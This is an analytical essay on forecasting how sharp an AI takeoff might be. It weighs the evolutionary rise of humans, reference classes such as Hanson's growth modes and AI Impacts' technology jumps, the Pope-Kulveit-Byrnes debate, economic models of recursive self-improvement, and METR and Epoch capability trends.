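If the last step from an ape's mind to a human one was easy, a forecaster might argue that AI developers will take it soon after they build something with an ape's abilities. AI would then pass through the human range very quickly.

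Now suppose the step was hard. The forecaster might argue that developers will be stuck below it for years while computers and every other part of their systems keep improving, and that all those improvements will take effect together when somebody finds the missing idea. Ngo describes a mechanism for this. If insights and computing power are complements, so that each makes the other more valuable, the same insight will produce a larger jump the later it arrives.

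Both stories are coherent, but if the step must have been either easy or hard, the two findings can't both make a sharp takeoff more likely than the forecaster already thought. The overall probability is an average of the two conditional ones:

P(sharp) = P(sharp | easy) × P(easy) + P(sharp | hard) × P(hard)

Suppose the forecaster puts a sharp takeoff at 40 per cent and considers an easy and a hard step equally likely. If learning that the step was easy would raise the estimate to 60 per cent, learning that it was hard must lower it to 20. Someone who would raise their estimate in both cases should have started with a higher one. They could consistently treat both findings as evidence for a sharp takeoff if they also thought there might have been no distinct last step, only steady improvement. But then the existence of a distinct step is their evidence, and its difficulty may add nothing.

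One can just as easily tell the opposite stories. If the step is easy, many developers might take it in small stages and at slightly different times. If it is hard, they might need decades of partial solutions, each a little more useful than the last. Earlier we saw that at most one hard step has probably happened since our line split from the chimpanzees'. That result doesn't favour either kind of takeoff unless we also know how much each stage of the step improves a mind, which we can't infer from the dates.

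The speed of the human rise raises a similar problem, because both a sudden rise and a steady one can be used to argue for a sharp AI takeoff. A sudden rise suggests that AI might cross a threshold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* argues from a steady rise. Yudkowsky reasons that if constant pressure from natural selection kept producing better brains without diminishing returns, then feedback should make a self-improving AI progress faster and faster.

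The two arguments are consistent, since the second relies on feedback rather than on a jump. If each improvement to hominid brains had taken ten times as long as the one before, that would have been evidence against the second argument. But a forecaster who accepts both arguments would expect a sharp takeoff whether our ancestors' intelligence had jumped or risen steadily, so learning which happened should hardly change their forecast.

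## Which other events count as transitions like this one?

A forecaster who can learn little from the human rise alone might try to add similar cases. With twenty past transitions like it, they could count how many were sudden and use that share as a starting estimate for AI. Such a share is a **base rate**, and the past events that supply it form a **reference class**. (The observer class in SSA is different, because its members are observers we might have been, not events that resemble a future one.)

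### One event, many classes

Suppose 60 per cent of new restaurants in a city close within three years. The figure is 30 per cent for those with experienced owners and 80 per cent for those on the harbour front. An experienced owner opening a restaurant on the harbour front asks a bank for a loan. All three figures are correct, and the bank can't tell from the records which one to use. There may be no earlier restaurants that share both features. The more closely a class of past cases resembles the new one, the fewer cases it contains, and there are no past cases in the class most like an AI takeoff.

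Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**. Many used to think it was a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that probabilities are always conditional. The restaurant has one probability of closing given its owner's experience and another given its address. But he concedes that this doesn't tell the bank which probability to act on.

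Treating probabilities as degrees of belief doesn't remove the difficulty either. According to *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023), we still have to work out which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs.

### The major evolutionary transitions

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, ending with the emergence of human societies with language. In the first three, self-copying molecules came together in compartments, separate genes joined into chromosomes, and the genetic code appeared. The next four produced cells with nuclei, sex, bodies made of many cells, and colonies with sterile workers.

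Eight transitions in about 4 billion years is one every 500 million years. If they came at a constant rate, the chance of another in any given century would be about 1 in 5 million.

The best reason to include AI is that these transitions typically bring new systems of inheritance, as Prokopenko and colleagues point out. Language, for example, let people pass on knowledge that their genes didn't contain. AI systems that could copy what they had learned straight into their successors would have another such system.

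The best reason not to use the class is that Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose its members for how they reorganised life, not for how quickly. More than a billion years passed between the first eukaryotes and the spread of large animals. The low base rate also comes from evolution, which had to wait for mutations in a way AI developers don't. The selection effect on our own past applies here too, since our ancestors went through most of these transitions.

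Researchers also disagree about which events belong on such a list. Hanson once proposed nine critical steps, from a suitable star to the settlement of space, which hasn't happened yet. The biologist Ádám Kun, whom Prokopenko and colleagues cite, compared the major transitions with a separate list of biological codes and found that only the genetic code and human language were on both. A forecaster who thinks AI matters because it is a new kind of code would therefore have only two precedents. Major changes followed much faster after language than after the genetic code, which is billions of years older than the first animals. People probably went from language to spacecraft within a few hundred thousand years.

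### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson counts the times when the world economy began to grow much faster. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) describes economic history as a sequence of growth modes, in each of which output doubles at regular intervals. He estimates that output doubled about every 225,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The economy therefore grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another transition multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

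Hanson's published forecasts vary more than this. In 1998 he expected output in the next growth mode to double in anything from a month to four years. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted curves to two million years of estimated world output and suggested a doubling time of days. By 2008 his range was a week to a month.

By then he had added older transitions. *Outside View of Singularity* lists four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In a magazine article quoted in *How Many Singularities Have There Been?* (2008), he starts with the growth of the universe and says that each new era grew 60 to 250 times as fast as the one before.

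Estimates of when the next transition will come depend on how we measure the gaps between transitions. Hanson found that each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next one took over. If "a few hundred" means 256, that is eight doublings, which take only 120 years at the industrial growth rate, so the next transition is already overdue by this measure. If transitions occur at a constant average rate of one per eight doublings, the probability of another within a century is 57 per cent. If we instead assume a constant rate per year, based on two transitions in the last 10,000 years, the probability is only 2 per cent. Each gap in years has also been 200 to 300 times shorter than the one before, but no transition came within 50 years of the start of industry, as that pattern would have predicted.

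The main advantage of this class is that it concerns sudden and lasting increases in growth, the subject of many takeoff forecasts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson admits that his theory is less reliable and testable than one in physics, but argues that economists often make insightful forecasts about unprecedented situations.

The main objection is that so few events qualify. Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, complains about forecasts that rest on just two transitions in human history. He suspects that people call them "phase shifts" to convince themselves that a simple law explains them. The researcher Ege Erdil replies that we can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either, so any forecast needs some model.

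A short calculation supports Holtz. Suppose the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve whose centre and width are both unknown. From speed-ups of 250 and 60, the best guess for the next one is about 122, but the 95 per cent prediction interval is too wide to be useful, running from 6.6 million times less than that to 6.6 million times more. The change from animal brains to humans provides a third speed-up. If it lay midway between the other two, the interval would shrink to between 3.5 and about 4,200, and the economy would double every 1.3 days at one extreme and every 4.2 years at the other. So even if another transition of this kind is coming, we can't tell from this class whether the economy would double in days or in years.

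The transitions may not be separate events. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first eight took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. None was more than three times as fast as the one before, so the industrial revolution could be part of a long, smooth acceleration. A threefold speed-up would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about seven years, not weeks. But the doublings after 1975 took 20 years or more, and that slowdown fits better with growth that stays at a steady rate between transitions.

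Better statistical methods may not settle the matter. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had built an elaborate model of the same history writes that the data are so bad the mathematics may give no more insight than informal debate.

Hanson's curves also suggest that the transition to farming was more abrupt than the transition to industry, because farming mostly replaced foraging, while industry mostly added to farming.

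### Jumps in technology

AI Impacts has built a much larger class from technological trends. Its earlier review counted about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, but its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) found far more.

The survey measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now raises it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so AI Impacts would record a jump of 95 years. The group calls a jump "large" if it is at least 100 years, and "robust" if, in its judgement, the new point clearly departs from the earlier trend.

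AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, including an Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, the chance of such a jump in a given trend was about 0.1 per cent a year, which comes to about 1 per cent in a decade or 10 per cent in a century. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. A forecaster would use the 1 per cent to estimate how likely AI is to jump in the next ten years, and the 14 per cent to estimate how likely it is to pass the human level in a jump, whenever that happens.

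The chance of a large jump also depends on the kind of trend. AI Impacts separates a product's features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of how well the product does its main job. Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 feature trends and in none of the 6 performance trends. By Laplace's rule, the next trend would have a 67 per cent chance of containing a large jump if it concerned a feature and about 13 per cent if it concerned performance. One could classify an AI system's score on a single test as a feature and its general usefulness as performance. The pattern fits Christiano's argument that abilities improve smoothly when people are always trying to improve them, although the survey has only six performance trends. Neither of its two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

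This class is large and explicitly defined, and its members, like AI, are the work of human engineers. But AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats the rates it found as loose upper bounds.

A jump in one measure can also have little practical importance. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for accelerating growth.

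### How far the forecast moves

Suppose three forecasters know the same history and ask how likely another transition is within a century, but each uses a different class:

| Class | Members | Chance of another within a century | What it would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major evolutionary transitions | 8 in 4 billion years | 1 in 5 million | A new way to organise life, at no particular speed |
| Growth modes, counted in years | 2 in 10,000 years | 2% | Possibly an economy that doubles in weeks or months |
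| Growth modes, counted in doublings | 1 per 8 doublings | 57% | The same |
| Jumps in technology | 14 large, robust jumps in 38 trends | 10% for any one trend | At least a century of progress at once, in one measure |

Even if all three classes are measured in years, their estimates differ by a factor of about half a million. This is partly because each class is based on a different definition of a transition, and not because of any arithmetical mistake. History doesn't show which definition an AI forecaster should use.

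### The dispute over method

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008. Hanson held that we understand anything new through abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its colour and texture to decide whether it would look good on a wall. No feature is superficial in itself, so we have to choose the abstraction that suits our purpose. Hanson took his abstractions from the economics of growth, because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases over decades. He thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were relevantly similar in those terms.

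Yudkowsky accepted that past results are the best guide when there are many cases with similar causes, especially since people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans. But he thought this method fails when the causes change, because people then argue about which cases are similar. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he would expect faster progress but wouldn't try to say how much faster. He also objected that calling brains, farming, industry and AI all "singularities" nearly settles the argument in advance.

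Hanson's appeal to well-tested abstractions is weaker than it seems. Economists have tested theories of growth on many countries and industries, but they haven't tested the claim that each new mode multiplies the growth rate by 60 to 250, which depends on the same few transitions. Hanson gave a 25 to 50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

Yudkowsky's method, causal reasoning, lacks a track record. He wondered how it had fared in the past when it conflicted with a trend whose causes were changing, and found it hard to think of a case. Causal reasoning also relies on past cases, but of the underlying mechanisms rather than the whole event. He pointed out that someone who knows how hemlock acts on nerves can predict that it will kill Socrates without having seen anyone drink it. But that knowledge comes from observing many other molecules. A similar analysis of AI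 would use evidence on how much research speeds up with more researchers or faster computers. There are far more cases of this kind than of whole transitions.

In the debate, Hanson also considered a class of cases that makes a sudden takeover look unlikely: groups that build tools to help them build better tools. In the 1960s the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart led a team that did this, and it introduced the public to the mouse and to linked text on a screen. This did not lead to a takeover, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson counted at most three bursts of such mutual improvement in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. The growth modes record only the successes, so a forecaster who relies on them alone leaves out groups like Engelbart's.

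Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI. He would compare such an AI only to the origin of life, and only in importance, not as a basis for extrapolation. Hanson saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 per cent.

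### "Outside view"

Hanson called his method the "outside view", a term from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo. It means forecasting from the statistics of similar cases instead of taking the "inside view", which is imagining how the event will unfold. *Outside View of Singularity* argues that people rely too much on inside views because they forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details.

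Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, argues that people should stop using the phrase "outside view" because its meaning has expanded too far, and now includes drawing analogies, extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Research on successful forecasters supports using base rates from suitable classes, but that doesn't make the other methods reliable. Kokotajlo also notes that the outside view would work much better for AI takeoffs if we had already lived through many of them.

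His advice helps separate the arguments above. Counting how many of 38 trends jumped is reference class forecasting, which goes wrong if the trends are unlike AI. Extending a series of doubling times is trend extrapolation, which goes wrong if the causes of growth change. Yudkowsky's comparison with the origin of life is an analogy, so it gives no rate. Calling all three "the outside view" makes it harder to see which error a forecaster might be making.

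### What a forecaster can do

One remedy is to average over the classes. The mean of the four probabilities in the table is 17 per cent, mostly because one of them is 57 per cent. Without that one, the mean is 4 per cent. The geometric mean of all four, which gives small probabilities more influence, is 0.4 per cent. The forecaster therefore still has to decide which classes to include and how to combine them. Averaging is easier to defend if each class is weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is that AI belongs to it, but those weights are judgements too.

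*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class when someone predicts many cases at once, but can't solve it for one case. A bank that lends to thousands of restaurants can find out which way of grouping them gives the best predictions, but we can't do the same for the first AI takeoff, which is a single case.

If we know what causes an outcome, another remedy is to group cases that share those causes. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem by defining probabilities in terms of causal models.

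The survey of technology includes cases that resemble Yudkowsky's threshold hypothesis. Aeroplanes became steadily faster from 1903, but this did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 the record jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Long-range missiles later produced a similar jump, and Grace thinks people could have predicted that one by watching rockets improve faster than planes. Someone who expects AI to cross a threshold could use these cases to decide what to measure beforehand.

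A forecaster who expects a threshold could not use examples chosen on that basis as independent support for it. A forecaster who expects steady progress could choose particle accelerators instead, whose performance never jumped by as much as ten years of progress at the previous rate. Both would get the result they expected, because each used their theory to choose the events that were supposed to test it.

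A forecaster who declines to use any base rate still needs some expectation. If they assume that growth will continue as it has in recent decades, they have in effect chosen those decades as their reference class.

A more limited use of the classes is to reject extreme claims. Over a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, weight for weight. Nuclear weapons were then about 4,500 times as powerful, so technology does not always improve smoothly. Important inventions do not always cause sudden changes either. Penicillin was a great advance, but AI Impacts found no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis when doctors began to use it. For claims between these extremes, a forecaster can work out the estimate under each plausible class and check whether the choice of class would change their decision. If a precaution is justified at a 2 per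 cent risk, they don't need to know whether the true risk is 2 per cent or 57 per cent.

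## How much should the evolutionary case move a forecast about AI?

An event is either in a reference class or not, but a forecaster may think human evolution is only partly relevant to AI. An example about height shows how to handle partial relevance.

How much the evolutionary case should move a forecast about AI depends on how closely evolution and AI development are related. They may be like siblings, like neighbours, or something in between. The heights of brothers and sisters have a correlation of about 0.5, so if a man's sister is 10 centimetres taller than the average woman, a sensible guess is that he is about 5 centimetres taller than the average man. There is still roughly a one in five chance that he is shorter than average. If the tall woman is only his neighbour, her height is no reason to guess that he is taller than average.

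### A model with two levels

Suppose every process that produces general intelligence goes through a transition. We measure the transition's steepness by how many times faster ability rises during it than before it, and we count in powers of ten, so a tenfold speed-up is 1 and a thousandfold speed-up is 3.

Some general fact about intelligence may make these transitions steep everywhere, or gentle everywhere. The model therefore gives all such processes a shared average steepness, which we don't know, and lets each process differ from it. Two variances describe our uncertainty:

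- s² is the variance of our beliefs about the shared average.
- τ² is the variance of individual processes around that average.

The steepness of evolution, E, and the steepness of AI, A, each have a total variance of s² + τ². Only the s² part is common to both, so the correlation between them is:

ρ = s² / (s² + τ²)

This is the **relevance correlation**, which measures how strongly a surprise about evolution should shift expectations about AI, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). If a forecaster expected a steepness of m in both cases and then learns E, the new best guess for AI is:

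m + ρ(E − m)

If both steepnesses follow bell curves, the standard deviation of the AI forecast also shrinks, but only by a factor of √(1 − ρ²).

Suppose, for illustration, that the forecaster first expects a tenfold speed-up for both the human rise and AI, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. They then learn that the human rise was a thousandfold speed-up.

| Relevance correlation | Best guess for AI's speed-up | 95% range | Chance of at least 100-fold |
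|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.11 to 910 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.18 to 1,400 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 2 to 5,000 | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation falls by half of one per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, the best guess becomes ten times higher, but the standard deviation falls by only 13 per cent, and the top of the range is still about 2,500 times the bottom. The correlation would have to be 0.87 to halve the standard deviation. So the evolutionary case can change a forecaster's best guess a good deal and still leave them almost as uncertain as before.

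The size of the shift also depends on how surprising the human rise is. We saw earlier that almost any technological species might find an abrupt rise in its own past. A forecaster who accepts this should have expected evolution to look steep in hindsight, whatever they expected of AI. Suppose they expected a speed-up of about 630-fold and found a thousandfold one. The difference is only 0.2 powers of ten, so even with a correlation of 0.5, their best guess for AI would rise only from 10-fold to about 13-fold.

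### Where the correlation comes from

We can't estimate the relevance correlation from the human case, because the probability of observing a given E depends on the sum of s² and τ², not on how the sum divides between them. If the sum stays the same, correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 make the human rise equally probable, so the Bayes factor between them is 1. As noted earlier, we can't learn how much cases vary from just one. To estimate τ² from data, we would need several independent developments of general intelligence, and AI would be the second.

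The number therefore has to come from arguments about mechanisms, which are easier to express in a slightly different version of the model. Let q be the probability that whatever made the human rise steep will also act on AI and make its rise exactly as steep. Otherwise, the two rises are unrelated. The relevance correlation then equals q, and the average forecast moves as far as before, but the forecast now has a spike at a thousandfold on top of the original wide curve. The chance of at least a 100-fold speed-up is 24 per cent if q is 0.1 and 58 per cent if q is 0.5.

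### The exploding cars

Pope argues in effect that q is zero. He sees no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration, if we understand the mechanism behind the human rise and it doesn't apply to AI.

He imagines engineers who want to build very reliable cars. None of their prototypes can yet carry as much as one strong person can. Someone worries that the cars will burst into flames once they become more powerful. None has done so, but an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., built cars that sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fitted its cars with armed landmines instead of hubcaps.

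Pope thinks other manufacturers can learn almost nothing from EVO-Inc.'s crashes. They may face a problem that looks similar, such as a fuel tank that could catch fire in a crash. But if they applied the lessons of EVO-Inc.'s crashes, they might put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing about the fuel tank.

Pope argues that human capabilities rose suddenly because culture began to preserve what each animal learned, which had previously been lost at death. To recreate those conditions, an AI developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times as much computing power as the outer one, and let it run without supervision. Researchers have built nested learning systems, but with a far smaller disparity. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later work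 got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

AI developers usually train each new model from scratch, which is a little like letting each generation die with what it learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before, so reusing the old computation would not help much. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, all the earlier models together used only 11 per cent as much as the newest one. AI therefore has no store of wasted learning comparable to the one he thinks culture released.

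The car example works because the landmines fully explain the explosions, so there is no need to suppose that cars in general tend to explode. If the engineers had removed the landmines from some EVO-Inc. cars and a few had still blown up, they would have had good reason to check their own cars. Similarly, if the loss of learning at death explains only part of the human rise, the rest might have a cause that also operates in AI. Pope's argument is valid, but it gives a correlation of exactly zero only if one is certain of both premises.

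### Do we know what caused the human rise?

Jan Kulveit, in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, rejects the first premise. He points out that animals have many ways of passing on information without genes. Parents teach their young, mothers' hormones affect their offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams to the next generation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons are "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. He thinks they could transmit a great deal of behaviour from parent to child. If such channels are so useful and evolve so readily, it would be odd if an enormous gain of this kind had been available and evolution had not produced it.

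Kulveit suggests that the main event may instead have been the start of cultural evolution. Once ideas could spread between brains faster than they died out, they began to evolve too, and this second evolutionary process led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and trade between specialists. Humans' ability to transmit more might then have been a result of culture, because culture gave them more worth transmitting.

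He illustrates the difference with a fantasy world in which anyone who repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50 per cent. Our ancestors might have been able to transmit far more than 128 bits for millions of years without anyone finding the right string. Once somebody did, it would spread rapidly. If one individual in 10,000 knew the string and children always learned it from their parents, more than half the population would know it after 23 generations. An observer who measured only how much parents could teach their children would have had no warning of this change.

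Comparing living humans with living chimpanzees may not reveal the cause either. Human children absorb much more knowledge from adults than young chimpanzees do, which seems to support Pope. But Kulveit notes that people have evolved for around ten thousand generations in a world shaped by culture, so this ability may have developed after humanity's rise began. Similarly, the harmlessness of chihuahuas doesn't show that dogs arose because some ancient wolves were unusually harmless.

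A defender of Pope can answer that animals may pass a lot of information to their young without it building up over generations. If young monkeys can learn at most a hundred skills from their parents, the thousandth generation will know no more than the second, and progress over time still depends on genes. On this view, the limit disappeared in humans. This is a good answer to the point about beavers and monkeys, but it leaves open what removed the limit. If one small change in the brain removed it, a small change to an AI system might also have a very large effect.

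Kulveit doubts the second premise too. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4, the model doesn't retain it in the next conversation, whereas a person would remember it. He takes this as a sign that AI systems learn very inefficiently compared with what is possible. A method that fixed the problem might produce a large gain, much as Pope thinks culture did for our ancestors.

None of this shows that the human case is a good guide to AI. Kulveit himself is sceptical of other attempts to draw strong conclusions from it, and says that our ignorance about the human rise mostly becomes ignorance about AI. In the model, not knowing the cause makes q uncertain, and the forecaster has to average over the possibilities. Suppose they are 80 per cent sure that Pope has identified the cause and, if he has, 80 per cent sure that it is absent from AI. If he is wrong, they think there is an even chance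 that the real cause applies to AI:

| Possibility | Probability | Relevance | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pope has the cause, and AI lacks it | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| Pope has the cause, and AI shares it | 16% | 1 | 0.16 |
| The cause is something else | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The total is 0.26, which would raise the average forecast in the earlier example from a tenfold to a 33-fold speed-up. So even someone who finds Pope largely convincing may have to give evolution some weight, because small doubts about his premises add up.

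### Engineers in the place of evolution

A different objection is about who or what designs the intelligent algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, raised it in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). In the analogy he argues against, people run an automated search, such as the gradient descent that adjusts a neural network's connections during training. The search designs an intelligent algorithm that its makers don't understand, just as evolution designed the brain. The finished algorithm can then think without further help from the search, just as a person can answer a question without further evolution.

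Byrnes thinks that AGI will need to be a learning algorithm and that automated search is a bad way to invent those. Search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on fairly simple principles, and one training run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each run took a month, a search that changed the algorithm after each one would get only 120 attempts in a decade. Engineers would look at the results, work out what went wrong and rewrite the code rather than wait for the search.

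He prefers to compare the human genome to a program's source code, a person's lifetime learning to the training of an AI system, and an adult's mind to the trained system. In this comparison, evolution corresponds only to the engineers who write the code.

Evolution is a blind process, so the six million years it has spent editing our genome since our line split from the chimpanzees' are no guide to how quickly engineers will edit an AI's code. But the gap between chimpanzees and people might be evidence that a fairly small edit can greatly change what a learner achieves. Even that evidence is hard to interpret, because the first people had to create culture before they could benefit from it. Byrnes points out that nobody had a reason to share ideas while no one was listening, or to listen while no one was sharing. AI developers don't have this problem, since they can train their systems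 on a culture that already exists.

Byrnes thought the evolution analogy might hold if the automated search produced a system that already understands the world and can keep extending its knowledge by itself. He considered this unlikely and thought GPT-3 had only part of what it would take. Language models that work on a problem for hours without any change to their weights come closer to this scenario than anything did in 2021, so his objection to the analogy may be somewhat weaker now.

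*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is too different from AI training to teach many detailed lessons. But Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out most of what makes culture powerful. He argues that progress needs new ideas, a way of selecting the good ones, and a way of building on them indefinitely. Pope concentrates on how many ideas people can transmit and notes that AI systems already transmit plenty. Byrnes replies that AI systems might still lack the ability to generate new ideas and select the good ones, and that their progress could change greatly once they had it.

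Byrnes gives the example of a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. AI systems could make similar progress using software that checks proofs, but there is no such checker for economics, military strategy or running a business. People make progress in those fields partly because they can judge whether an idea makes sense, and this judgement improves with practice. In January 2025, he wrote that publicly available AI systems did not have all three ingredients to any significant degree, but that unreleased ones might already be developing them.

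Byrnes also replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev, who built human beings 100,000 years ago, left them alone, and has just come back. Their brains are basically the same as when she left, but they have invented nuclear weapons and video games. Byrnes uses the story to argue that a learner can transform its own abilities without anyone improving its design. He expects AI to go through such a transition, but he would bet that it will be more gradual than a single training run, and he mentions a couple of years as a possibility.

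*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses Ev to reconcile the evolutionary analogy with Pope's criticism of it. It argues that the important feature of the human story is slack, not the cycle of birth and death. Slack is the extent to which a learning process runs without close supervision. If this is right, the relevance correlation depends partly on what developers do. A system that gets feedback on every task has little in common with Ev's abandoned humans, but a large group of AI systems left to do research by themselves for months would have much more.

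### Feedback loops of AI's own

Pope describes two ways a fast takeoff could happen that don't depend on the evolutionary analogy. AI systems might contribute to AI research, and progress might accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They might also seek out their own training data, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments to get better at bioengineering. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human rise, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than everything before it.

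Feedback loops of this kind don't make evolution more relevant, though people sometimes offer them as a reply to Pope. If AI can speed up AI research, the forecaster should raise m, their starting expectation for AI, and leave ρ unchanged. Our ancestors could not redesign their own brains, so their history is not evidence about what happens when a mind can redesign itself.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by Cunningham and eight other economists, examines when such loops would be strong enough to matter. It notes that almost every technology is part of some feedback loop, in which today's output becomes one of tomorrow's inputs. It defines a stricter condition, **self-sustaining acceleration**, in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power for training. Some people have assumed that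 automating all AI research would be enough to cause this.

AI progress might not accelerate even if AI systems do all the research. Suppose each doubling of their ability makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each doubling also takes twice as much research as the last, it will take a third longer, and progress will slow down. But if each doubling makes research 2.5 times as fast, the next will take only 80 per cent as long as the last. If the first doubling took 12 months, all the later ones would fit within five years of the start, though a physical limit would eventually stop them. The paper derives similar conditions for a series of simple models. These conditions depend on elasticities, which measure how much an output responds to a change in an input.

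Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include the rest of the economy in their model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, in which growth becomes infinite. The timing shouldn't be taken literally, but economists can check and improve the estimates behind it by studying how research responds to more researchers or better tools. They have no comparable way to refine an estimate of how relevant evolution is.

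### What measurements of AI add

In a note on the economists' paper published by METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, two researchers say they study self-improvement to forecast AI capabilities. Capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and the question is whether to expect that growth to speed up. Measurements of it are the most direct evidence of how steep AI's own progress is.

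METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives these approximate figures:

| Year | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
| 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

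The horizon grew eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in the first three of these intervals, and the last figure is from early in its year, so the growth is close to exponential. Import AI reports that METR forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks it reasonable to expect a horizon of around 100 hours by the end of 2026. That would be about 17 times the 2025 figure, a bigger increase than in any earlier interval. Many tasks in AI research take a person only a few hours, so the trend is also relevant to how soon the feedback loops could begin.

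Over a longer period, the trend has become steeper. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR later corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

In May 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It also described its June figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust. METR's tasks couldn't reliably distinguish a system with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 200-hour horizon, so a sudden jump above 16 hours might not show up on its chart.

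The research group Epoch AI has a measure without this particular problem. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and its earlier data. Epoch found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, and it puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-5 would have predicted about 165 for September 2026, so Astra was less than two months ahead of that trend. But the index doesn't measure how much each extra point matters in practice, and a steady rise in points could still produce a sudden change in what people use AI for.

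Both measures therefore show progress becoming roughly twice as fast around 2024. Neither shows anything like the thousandfold speed-up in the illustration.

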